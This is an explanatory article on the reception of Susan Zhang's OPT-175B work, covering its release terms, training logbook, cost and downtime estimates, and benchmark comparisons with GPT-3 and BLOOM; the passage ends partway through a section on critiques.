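# Reception and influence of Susan Zhang's OPT work on open language model research

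## GPT-3, BLOOM and the release of OPT-175B in 2022

OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformer) is a family of language models that Meta AI released in May 2022. The largest, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020 and sold access to. Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal led the team, which built OPT so that researchers elsewhere could study the inner workings of a model like GPT-3. Along with the models, the team published the 114-page logbook that OPT-175B's engineers kept day by day during training.

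### Parameters and weights

A language model predicts text. It takes in a passage as a series of tokens, each often a word or part of one, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the paper on another model of OPT-175B's size, write the probability of a passage of T tokens as the product of these single predictions:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

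To generate text, a program picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the step.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. As CNRS, the French national research centre, explains in its press release *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been further trained to carry out requests. The trained parameter values are usually called "weights". The OPT team stored them in a 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per parameter, so the weights of OPT-175B take up about 350 gigabytes.

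An open-weight model has weights that others can download, whatever the licence and whether or not its data and code are public. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, trace what happens inside it as it makes a prediction, and train it further.

Le Scao and colleagues recount that larger models tended to do better, with improvements that were sometimes predictable and sometimes sudden. GPT-3 also popularised few-shot prompting, in which the user includes a few solved examples in the input and the model continues the pattern without retraining. A test with no examples is called zero-shot. Researchers naturally wanted to examine the inner workings of a model that could pick up tasks this way.

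### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI had published the weights of its previous model, GPT-2, in stages. It later told the US government that it had released the full set after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, but from June 2020 it offered the model through an API (application programming interface), which let customers send text to its servers and get text back.

When asked why it had not open-sourced its models, OpenAI first said that commercial sales helped pay for its work. It also cited safety. In *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that it could cut off an API customer who used the model for spam or harassment, but that nobody could adjust access to an open release "if it turns out to have harmful applications". In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which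 it described as part of building a cloud platform that "democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) said it would keep offering the model to everyone else through the API.

An API is enough for many purposes, such as measuring how often a model answers correctly or produces abuse. But its users cannot inspect the computation behind an answer or be sure exactly which system produced it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) faced the second problem in *OPT*, the paper that accompanied the release. When they compared OPT-175B with davinci, the GPT-3 base model on OpenAI's API, on hate speech detection, they could only speculate that the API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked.

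Before OPT-175B, no conventional language model of GPT-3's size had weights open to outside researchers. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had released GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022. Meta's own researchers had released conventional models of up to 13 billion parameters and much larger sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Google had published the code of its 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer but not the trained weights, according to the newsletter item *GPT-Free*.

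### The OPT team and its aim

The OPT paper has 19 authors and lists the first three, Zhang, Roller and Goyal, as equal contributors. An appendix on contributions lists only Zhang under initial planning. Zhang was also one of five people who worked on the training infrastructure and early experiments, one of ten who trained and monitored OPT-175B, one of three who trained the smaller models and one of four who wrote the paper. Zhang and Christopher Dewan prepared the code for release. The appendix credits other people with curating the training data and running the evaluations.

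Zhang did most of the public explaining of OPT-175B. Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), is credited to Zhang, Mona Diab and Luke Zettlemoyer, and a follow-up in July is credited to Zhang alone. In *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Fu (2023) introduced a Stanford talk by Zhang on the "trials" of developing the model and described Zhang as a research engineer who had earlier scaled reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and reward) at OpenAI.

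The OPT team aimed to match GPT-3's range of sizes and, roughly, its performance, while using newer data collection methods and more efficient training. Zhang and colleagues argued that the research community as a whole should define risk, bias and toxicity, and that it could not do so without models to examine. According to Meta AI, the lack of direct access meant that only those with enough capital to access models of this scale could work on detecting and reducing harm.

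Zhang and her colleagues largely followed GPT-3's published design to get a comparable model, partly for transparency and partly because departing from it might have made training less stable. The training text was their own mixture of about 180 billion tokens, mostly English, from existing collections of books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions. A bias found in OPT-175B is evidence about models of this kind, but because the training data differed, researchers would still have to check whether GPT-3 shares it.

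### What Meta released

On 3 May 2022 Meta released seven smaller models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for anyone to download. A 66-billion-parameter model followed later that month, as The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) reported in an update of 23 May. Because the team had trained all of them on the same data with similar settings, researchers could compare them to isolate the effect of size.

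OPT-175B was available only on request. Meta offered it to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. *GPT-Free* adds that the terms excluded military researchers and anyone working with biometric or surveillance data. In the July follow-up, Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), Zhang explained that Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industry-lab address and described their intended research in detail, and that staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. The caution also reflected the view of Zhang and colleagues that the technology was premature for commercial deployment.

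Researchers who had permission to use OPT-175B still needed the hardware to run it. Meta AI said that its code could run the model on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which was modest by the standards of the field but still too much for many university groups. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence as saying that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model".

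Along with the weights, the team released the logbook and metaseq, the code it had used to train the models. Zhang and colleagues called metaseq the final authority on any detail that the paper left out. They published the logbook to show how much computing and human labour a run takes when machines fail or training goes wrong. Meta did not distribute the assembled training data, although the collections in it were already public.

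### BLOOM

BigScience released BLOOM, a second open-weight model of GPT-3's size, on 12 July 2022, ten weeks after OPT. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face had started BigScience, a research collaboration, with French language researchers in the spring of 2021. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, including linguists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, and hundreds contributed directly to the models, data or tools that the project released.

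Like the OPT team, BigScience objected to limited access to large language models. Le Scao and colleagues argued that few institutions could afford to build them and that, as a result, most were trained mainly on English text. They trained BLOOM on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), BLOOM was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters for almost all of these languages.

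BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer supplied by the French state. The final run used 384 GPUs from 11 March to 6 July 2022, under a computing grant that Hugging Face valued at about €3 million. Access was less restricted than for OPT-175B. Anyone who accepted a licence with restrictions on harmful uses could download the full model and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Le Scao and colleagues presented BLOOM as a step towards "democratizing" the technology. Microsoft had used the same word about its exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Meta had used it about OPT-175B, which researchers had to apply to use.

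BLOOM and OPT-175B were natural competitors, but their developers had different goals. The OPT team wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which worked mainly in English, while BigScience wanted to build a multilingual model and document how a large collaboration did it.

### The cost of GPT-3 and of OPT-175B

Neither OpenAI nor Meta published the full cost of its project. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated the resources each project needed. The ranges in brackets are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

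| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Computing cost including trials and experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

On the central figures the final run had become seven times cheaper in two years. The amount of arithmetic had hardly changed. A standard approximation puts it at six operations per parameter per token, and for a model of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the length of GPT-3's training and of the schedule that the OPT team planned, that gives

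$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. What had changed, mainly, was the hardware. OpenAI used V100 GPUs and Meta used their successor, the A100, which by Cottier's account rented for a similar price and could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's engineers could also draw on free software for spreading a large model over many chips, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

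Meta's team trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs. Glenn Lockwood, in his reference page *OPT-175B*, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and infers from names left in the team's records that Meta used Microsoft's Azure cloud. If he is right, Meta trained its open copy of GPT-3 on the same company's cloud as the original, which Microsoft said OpenAI had trained on its Azure supercomputer.

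The second row of the table is less certain than the first. Cottier based it on the assumption that a whole project uses two to five times the computing of its final run, which came from intuition and one expert's opinion. The OPT team's carbon accounts offer a rough check. Zhang and colleagues put the emissions from developing OPT-175B at 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against a published estimate of 500 for GPT-3, which is the source of Meta's claim to have used one-seventh of the carbon. In a footnote, they add that including experiments, smaller models and idle time would roughly double their figure. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, this suggests a multiplier near the bottom of Cottier's range and a total cost nearer $3.5 million than $6 million. The team size also depends on who is counted, since Cottier reduced the 19 authors to a core team of 11 partly by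 leaving out people who worked only on matters such as bias and toxicity.

All of these comparisons treat OPT-175B as equivalent to GPT-3, but not everyone who used it agreed. Judgements of the work also differ on what publishing the logbook achieved, whether OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3 and BLOOM, and whether its release led to LLaMA, the family of language models Meta released in February 2023, and to the open-weight models that followed.

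## The published logbook and openness about training runs

OPT-175B's engineers wrote the logbook while they were on call. Some entries are a few words long, such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "We need to swap out 68". Others explain why an engineer changed a setting or gave up on a run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that teach the subject through OPT-175B, points out that charts of a run's progress do not show these reasons.

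Zhang described the same months in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2022. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains an attendee's unofficial notes on the talk. The notes have at least one error, giving the planned amount of training data as 300 million tokens instead of 300 billion, but they agree on the main events with the course notes, which draw on the logbook.

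### Ten false starts

According to Teague, the project began with five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months to use them. The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days if it ran without interruption, which left about two months for design and tuning.

The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from other work in their laboratory. They then tried a lower weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters towards zero), the settings published for GPT-3 and different limits on the size of the gradients, often returning to earlier settings. They learned nothing from some of these attempts because the code for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's arithmetic across several GPUs, had a bug that they found only later.

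Run 11 was the first attempt at the full run. As it ran into trouble, the team changed one of the mathematical functions inside each layer, changed how the model represents word order, and learned to keep a few spare GPUs for when others failed. The team eventually abandoned run 11 for run 12, which became OPT-175B. Run 12 was also interrupted. One logbook entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where the number after the point apparently counts restarts.

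### Machine failures and loss divergences

All the GPUs had to finish each training step together, so one faulty machine could stop the whole run. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of the cluster over two months. They estimated from the difference between those numbers that the system had also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

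Loss divergences were harder to deal with, because no machine had failed. At each step the program works out the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error, or loss. An algorithm called Adam turns recent gradients into an update $u_t$, and the parameters $\theta$ move by that update times the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

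Very small gradients round to zero in the 16-bit format used for OPT-175B's weights. The program therefore multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by the same factor. It lowered the factor when the gradients became too large for the format.

A divergence typically began with a sharp rise in the loss. Around the same time, the scaling factor fell towards zero and the outputs of the model's final layer grew. The engineers stopped the run and looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the final layer's outputs shrank. They lowered the learning rate, restarted from there and checked whether the loss came down again.

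Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient $g$ longer than a threshold $c$ without changing its direction:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Lowering the gradient clipping threshold $c$ from 1.0 to 0.3 made training more stable. Other mid-run changes had mixed results. The team replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they changed back. Resetting the loss scaling factor fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software kept the final layer's outputs smaller and ran faster.

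Google's engineers handled similar trouble differently when training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They went back about 100 training steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. When they later fed the skipped text to the model, the loss did not jump, so the text alone could not have caused the trouble.

In April 2023 a Meta team with Zhang as last author proposed an explanation. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, traced the problem to the way Adam computes its update:

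$$u_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Adam works well when successive gradients are roughly independent. If they become correlated, it can make large updates that are almost unrelated to the direction that reduces the loss. The team saw no explosive divergence in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, but they saw moderate instability at 65 billion and prominent spikes at 546 billion. They acknowledged that confirming the theory would take comparable runs with a different optimizer. Several people who worked on OPT also worked on this paper, but the problem it studies comes from Google's report on PaLM, not from the logbook.

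### How much time the run lost

The OPT team's closing update puts the run at $4.30 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At 147 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) on each of 992 GPUs, that takes about 34 days:

$$\frac{4.30 \times 10^{23}}{992 \times 147 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.95 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 34\ \text{days}$$

The run spanned 63 calendar days. On these figures, 54% of the time went into the finished model.

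Other estimates of the time lost differ widely. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) compares an ideal training time of 25 days with the actual 57 and concludes that failures wasted 56% of the run. In *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues use the logbook to estimate that the run took 54 days, 18 of them spent on errors.

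| Basis | Productive days | Total days | Productive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992 GPUs, first to last calendar day | 34 | 63 | 54% |
| 992 GPUs, Zhang's figure for the length of the run | 34 | 56 | 61% |
| 1,024 GPUs, first to last calendar day | 33 | 63 | 52% |
| 1,024 GPUs, Zhang's figure for the length of the run | 33 | 56 | 59% |
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 25 | 57 | 44% |
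| Zhu and colleagues | 36 | 54 | 67% |

The difference in GPU counts matters least. Meta gave the team 1,024 GPUs and the run used 992, presumably with the rest as spares. The one-week difference between 56 and 63 days matters more and has no published explanation.

The survey's 25 days is probably too short. It matches the $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations of the standard approximation. Large runs often save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again later in the same step, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight:

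$$8 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) = 4.2 \times 10^{23}$$

That is close to the team's own total. If the 147 teraFLOP/s figure also includes the repeated work, as seems likely, dividing the smaller total by it overstates the loss.

Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 36 productive days is easier to reconcile with the team's figures. The OPT paper gives the speed as "up to" 147 teraFLOP/s, so the average was probably lower, and an average of 139 would account for the estimate. The run therefore probably lost between a third and a half of its time, including time spent repeating steps after returning to a checkpoint.

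In the logbook, the engineers put the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the 34 days of required computation would cost about $2.0 million and the full 63 days about $3.8 million, so an estimate based only on the required computation would omit almost half the cost.

Zhang and colleagues hoped the logbook would draw attention to what carbon estimates leave out. They claimed that OPT's carbon footprint was one-seventh of GPT-3's, but the fraction rises to about three-tenths when their figure includes experiments, smaller models and idle time. A fair comparison would need the same additions for GPT-3. They also warned that developers had no standard way of calculating such figures and did not always report them.

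### Why the team published, and the limits of the record

Zhang and colleagues wanted to be "fully accountable" for how they had developed the model. They wrote that earlier papers generally left out the human work needed to keep a run going, probably because the researchers lacked the resources to test each mid-run change separately. They hoped that showing how they had made ad hoc decisions would help the field make better ones. In Meta AI's July 2022 follow-up, Zhang added that the notes could help newcomers with details "not easily captured in published papers".

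Zhang was open about how improvised the work had been. According to the abstract of the Stanford talk in March 2023, which Fu circulated, the experiments would look "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice. By Teague's account, the audience at NeurIPS heard that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

The logbook gives other engineers limited evidence about why a fix worked. When someone lowered the learning rate and the run recovered, the team knew the restart had worked, but not whether the lower rate was the reason. To find out, they would also have had to restart from the same checkpoint at the old rate. One day of that on the full cluster would have cost $60,000 and used up a day of a three-month allocation.

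Experiments on smaller models did not reliably predict how larger ones would train. The engineering conference @Scale lists the difficulty of carrying over results from small experiments among the topics of a talk on OPT-175B. Teague also noted that the 66-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one, so instability did not simply increase with size.

Another team could not have repeated the run exactly. It would have needed the assembled training data, which Meta did not distribute, and would have had to make the same interventions at the same steps. The logbook is good evidence of what the run required and how it went wrong, but much weaker evidence of which remedies worked, and it cannot show whether any of them harmed the model.

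### BigScience's earlier disclosures

Teague understood from the NeurIPS talk that this was "apparently the first time" a large language model's developers had released their log. BigScience was arguably earlier, since it published live measurements from BLOOM's training, which began in March 2022. The OPT paper links to those measurements in a footnote.

BigScience's engineers also published notes on their experiments. In one experiment they halved the learning rate, but the loss spiked at about step 11,500 and took some 2,000 steps to recover. They wrote that most runs did not recover from a spike without intervention, and listed ways to rescue one, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the text that came next. OPT's logbook is full of the same kinds of problems and decisions.

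Meta's claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. BLOOM was still training in May 2022, so BigScience could not yet have published the record of a finished run of that size. The two teams also shared a complaint. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says that the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models rarely gets any attention, and describes BLOOM's hardware and software to change that.

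Because Meta had published the problems it had while training OPT-175B, Le Scao and colleagues could compare BLOOM's final run with it. They reported one or two GPU failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model soon recovered, and wrote that BLOOM needed less human intervention than OPT-175B.

### Who used the logbook

Teachers and students found the logbook useful early on. A member of the fast.ai course forum recommended it in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* after the course's teacher had advised keeping a record of experiments. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* draws lessons from the logbook, citing the tensor parallelism bug as a reason to test code before an expensive run and the cost of $2,500 an hour as a reason to start with small, cheap experiments.

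Researchers have mostly used OPT-175B's records as data on failures. *Unicron* (2024), a paper on automatic recovery, reports that a typical group of 128 GPUs on Alibaba's cloud fails between one and seven times a week. It finds a similar pattern of sporadic failures in OPT's training. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, cites the logs for the practice of lowering the learning rate before a restart.

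Meta later published figures for a far larger run. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Dividing each run's count by its number of GPUs and days gives a rough comparison.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPU-days |
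|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 105 restarts in 63 days, partly estimated | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week | 0.4–0.7 |
| Typical group on Alibaba's cloud | 128 | 1–7 a week | 1.1–7.8 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.5 |

The sources do not all count the same events, but the differences in failure rate are large enough to suggest that OPT-175B's cluster was less reliable than those that trained BLOOM and Llama 3. On a given day, each of its GPUs was about three and a half times as likely to interrupt training as one of Llama 3's. The OPT-175B cluster's failure rate was still near the low end of the range on Alibaba's cloud, so failure rates predicted from the logbook would have been too high for some clusters and too low for others.

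Slides from a June 2026 talk still cited OPT-175B's 35 manual restarts, comparing them with Llama 3's interruptions, 99% of which needed no manual recovery (sam.onl, 2026). The slides also attributed "frequent loss spikes" to BLOOM, although its developers reported only one in the final run.

### Openness in later projects

Few developers have followed Meta in publishing a complete daily record. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, links to OPT's logbook and says that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions". Its own account of hardware problems is a short summary.

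The AI company Imbue published a detailed guide to building the cluster on which it trained a 70-billion-parameter model, and released the scripts it used to check the machines. The notes to a podcast about that work, *State of the Art*, suggest, with a question mark, that nobody had offered this much practical detail since OPT-175B. BLOOM is arguably a counterexample, but the remark shows that OPT was still the example that came to mind.

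Other projects have disclosed different parts of the training process. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs. The team saved 360 checkpoints and tabulated the types of hardware failure. It also kept four spare machines ready to replace faulty ones, much as OPT's engineers had learned to do, but the paper does not mention OPT when describing this. Many teams would have thought of it on their own, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

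*Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, about a 32-billion-parameter model, is the closest in spirit to OPT's logbook. It shows the loss jumping to a higher level and staying there. The team skipped the step where this happened and tried another optimizer, but neither solved the problem. They finally adopted QK norm, which limits the size of certain values inside the model, and admitted that they had been "too proud, too foolish" to try it sooner. They credit the idea to other teams' experience in general and do not name OPT in that account.

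Meta changed the form of its own disclosure with Llama 3, publishing a table that sorts the interruptions by cause, with 148 due to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. The table is more systematic than anything in the OPT paper and more useful to someone planning a cluster. But it leaves out the decisions engineers made when the loss diverged without a hardware fault, which the logbook recorded better than anything else.

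## OPT-175B's quality compared with GPT-3 and BLOOM

Zhang and colleagues called OPT-175B "comparable to GPT-3". Published tests mostly support this claim if "GPT-3" means davinci, the original base model. OPT-175B looked poor when some critics compared it with OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models.

### Zero-shot and few-shot results in the OPT paper

The OPT team tested its models on 16 standard tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story, answering school science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. The team copied GPT-3's prompts and setup as closely as it could and compared its results mainly with OpenAI's published scores. In zero-shot tests, OPT's average was close to GPT-3's across model sizes.

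That average leaves out two tasks, MultiRC (reading comprehension) and WiC (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), because each seemed to favour one family of models. GPT-3 did better on MultiRC and OPT did better on WiC, so leaving out both probably did not bias the average much. Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce GPT-3's MultiRC scores when they ran davinci, and they found its WiC scores questionable for a task with only two possible answers.

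| Zero-shot result for OPT | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Roughly level with GPT-3 | 10 |
| Worse than GPT-3 | 2 (ARC Challenge, MultiRC) |
| Better than GPT-3 | 1 (WiC) |
| Erratic for both families | 3 (CB, BoolQ, WSC) |

The paper reports three worse results but names only two, and the results add up to 16 only if two were worse.

The erratic results probably come from small test sets. CB had only 56 questions. For a model that gets half of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of its score is

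$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{56}} \approx 0.067$$

or almost seven percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models could easily be luck.

The few-shot evidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the text that OPT and GPT-3 performed similarly on average when given one or more examples, but they wrote in the caption to the chart of those results that OPT "lags behind GPT-3 models". Few-shot prompting had made GPT-3 famous, so this matters more than a small gap on one task would.

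OPT-175B did surprisingly well at dialogue. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, it scored 0.185 for word overlap with the real replies, while BlenderBot 1, which Meta had trained specifically for dialogue, scored 0.183. The OPT team suspected that the test conversations had leaked into the training data, so it also evaluated the model on an unpublished test set and got the same score.

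### Hate speech, stereotypes and toxic output

Zhang and colleagues ran davinci themselves for their tests of bias and hate speech detection. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged statements that are hateful with the share of hateful statements that the model flags.

| Test | davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection, zero-shot (F1, higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.667 |
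| Hate speech detection, one example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Hate speech detection, few-shot, two possible answers | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Hate speech detection, few-shot, three possible answers | 0.672 | 0.812 |
| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score (lower is better) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet combined score (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 |

OPT-175B outscored GPT-3's davinci model on all four hate speech detection tests, but the zero-shot win may mean little, because a model that always answers yes would also get an F1 score of 0.667 if half the statements were hateful. The few-shot scores are stronger evidence, although davinci's fall to 0.354 looks more like a problem with the prompt or the API than an inability to recognise hate speech.

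CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a sentence that expresses a stereotype to a similar one that does not. OPT-175B did worse than davinci in seven of nine categories, tied on disability and did better on religion. On StereoSet, it showed slightly less stereotyping than davinci (59.9 against 60.8) but was slightly worse at preferring sensible sentences, so the combined scores were nearly equal. These results are weak evidence that OPT-175B was the more biased model.

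The evidence on toxic output is stronger. The team had OPT-175B continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times, and its continuations were more toxic than those of davinci or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training text, which could have made the model better at recognising abuse and also more likely to produce it. They chose not to reduce the toxicity in the first release because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3.

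*OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* also reported that OPT-175B often repeated itself and could get stuck in a loop. Sampling each token according to its probability made loops rarer but did not eliminate them. When a user typed an instruction, the model tended to write a dialogue that opened with the instruction instead of carrying it out, which is normal for a base model.

### HELM's comparison under the same conditions

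In the OPT paper, most GPT-3 scores came from OpenAI's tests and the OPT scores from Meta's. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) avoided this mismatch in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) by testing 30 models from 12 organisations themselves. HELM has 16 core tasks, all in English. The team gave every model the same prompts, usually with five solved examples, and repeated the tests with three different sets of examples. Before HELM, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of these tasks.

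HELM ranks models by their win rate. If model $m$ has accuracy $a_s(m)$ on task $s$, and there are $S$ tasks and $M$ models, its win rate is

$$W(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m' \neq m} \mathbf{1}\left[a_s(m) > a_s(m')\right]$$

The term in the inner sum is 1 when $m$ beats the other model and 0 when it does not. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so the win rate is a poor measure of the size of a gap.

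OPT-175B, davinci (the original GPT-3) and BLOOM were among the ten most accurate models. OPT-175B was the most accurate open-weight model, and BLOOM was near the bottom of the ten. In its own summary of the results, BigScience put BLOOM roughly level with davinci and behind OPT. OPT-175B therefore seems to have done at least as well as the original GPT-3, and probably a little better.

HELM's ranking of models this close together is not very reliable. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) redrew HELM's 16 tasks at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and found that an equally reasonable choice of tasks could well have produced a different ranking. Even with the tasks fixed, neighbouring models often swapped places when they redrew the test questions, though models two places apart rarely did. So HELM is good evidence that OPT-175B was not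 far behind davinci, but weaker evidence that it was ahead.

The format of the questions also greatly affects OPT-175B's scores. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. OPT-175B scored 79.1%, making it one of the most accurate models, when Liang and colleagues put each possible answer in a separate zero-shot prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed the answers together in a multiple-choice format and gave five solved examples. The OPT team followed OpenAI's method of testing GPT-3 with separate prompts, so the OPT paper tested the model in a format that suited it.

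OPT-175B did much worse on HELM's toxicity detection test than on the OPT paper's hate speech test. It scored 50.1% at judging whether online comments were toxic, about the same as guessing. Most other models were also inaccurate. Small changes to the text, such as typing errors, lowered accuracy further. On comments that mentioned Black people, OPT-175B's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8%. The two tests used different comments, prompts and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but OPT-175B's advantage on the hate speech test is not dependable because it disappeared on a second dataset.

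OPT-175B was much stronger at predicting raw text. HELM measures this in bits per byte. For a text of $B$ bytes and $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower score means that the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. OPT-175B, the 66-billion-parameter OPT and BLOOM were among the five models with consistently low scores. OPT-175B had the lowest score on a collection of tweets, although it did worse on African American English (2.114 bits per byte) than on White English (1.506). OPT's low scores may partly reflect its training data, which included parts of the Pile, one of the test collections. Low scores did not reliably predict accuracy on HELM's other tasks.

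OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. On artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, it scored 65.1%. OPT-175B came next among the text models with 29.4%, ahead of davinci, the predecessor of text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so comparing it with OPT-175B tests the effect of that tuning as well as the quality of the base model. Bommasani, Liang and Lee reported in *Language Models are Changing AI* that instruction tuning let a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model compete with a model ten times its size.

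### BigScience's comparison of BLOOM with OPT

BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT on English tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It used five prompts per task, which people had written without trying them on a model. OPT-175B generally scored higher when the prompt included no examples (zero-shot). With one example, BLOOM scored higher on four tasks and matched OPT-175B on the others. BigScience concluded that training on many languages had not hurt BLOOM's performance in English.

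These results are weak evidence for comparing the two models. On most of the tasks, both models' average accuracy across prompts was close to chance, and BigScience itself attributed the success of individual prompts mainly to statistical variation. HELM covered more English tasks, and OPT-175B outperformed BLOOM on them even though BLOOM had trained on 22% more tokens. Spreading those tokens over so many languages probably weakened BLOOM's English performance. The two models also differed in design and in the sources of their text, so the comparison does not isolate the size of that effect.

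Some later writers overstated BLOOM's results. The 2023 survey *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* reports that BLOOM outperformed OPT at all model sizes, but BigScience had found no consistent difference between the two families on SuperGLUE.

BLOOM was clearly better than OPT-175B in languages other than English. It beat OPT-175B at summarising how-to articles in a test covering nine languages, which is unsurprising because OPT was trained mostly on English text. BLOOM also translated well between languages that were common in its training data. On a standard scale of overlap with human translations, it scored 45.0 for English to French but only 1.3 for Swahili to Yoruba, because its training data included very little text in either of those two African languages.

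The code results do not include OPT. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, BLOOM solved 15.5% with one attempt and 55.5% with 100 attempts per problem. GPT-NeoX, with about a ninth of BLOOM's parameters, solved 15.4% and 41.2%. Code made up about 11% of BLOOM's training data, while the OPT team listed no code collections in OPT's. BLOOM was therefore probably better than OPT at programming, but these tests do not measure the difference.

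### Yang's argument that OPT and BLOOM failed

In February 2023, Jingfeng Yang argued in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* that neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM had reproduced GPT-3. Yang considered a reproduction a failure if a model of similar or larger size did not match the results in the original GPT-3 paper. Yang doubted the OPT team's claim of parity beyond the tasks the team had tested, citing HELM and users' experience.

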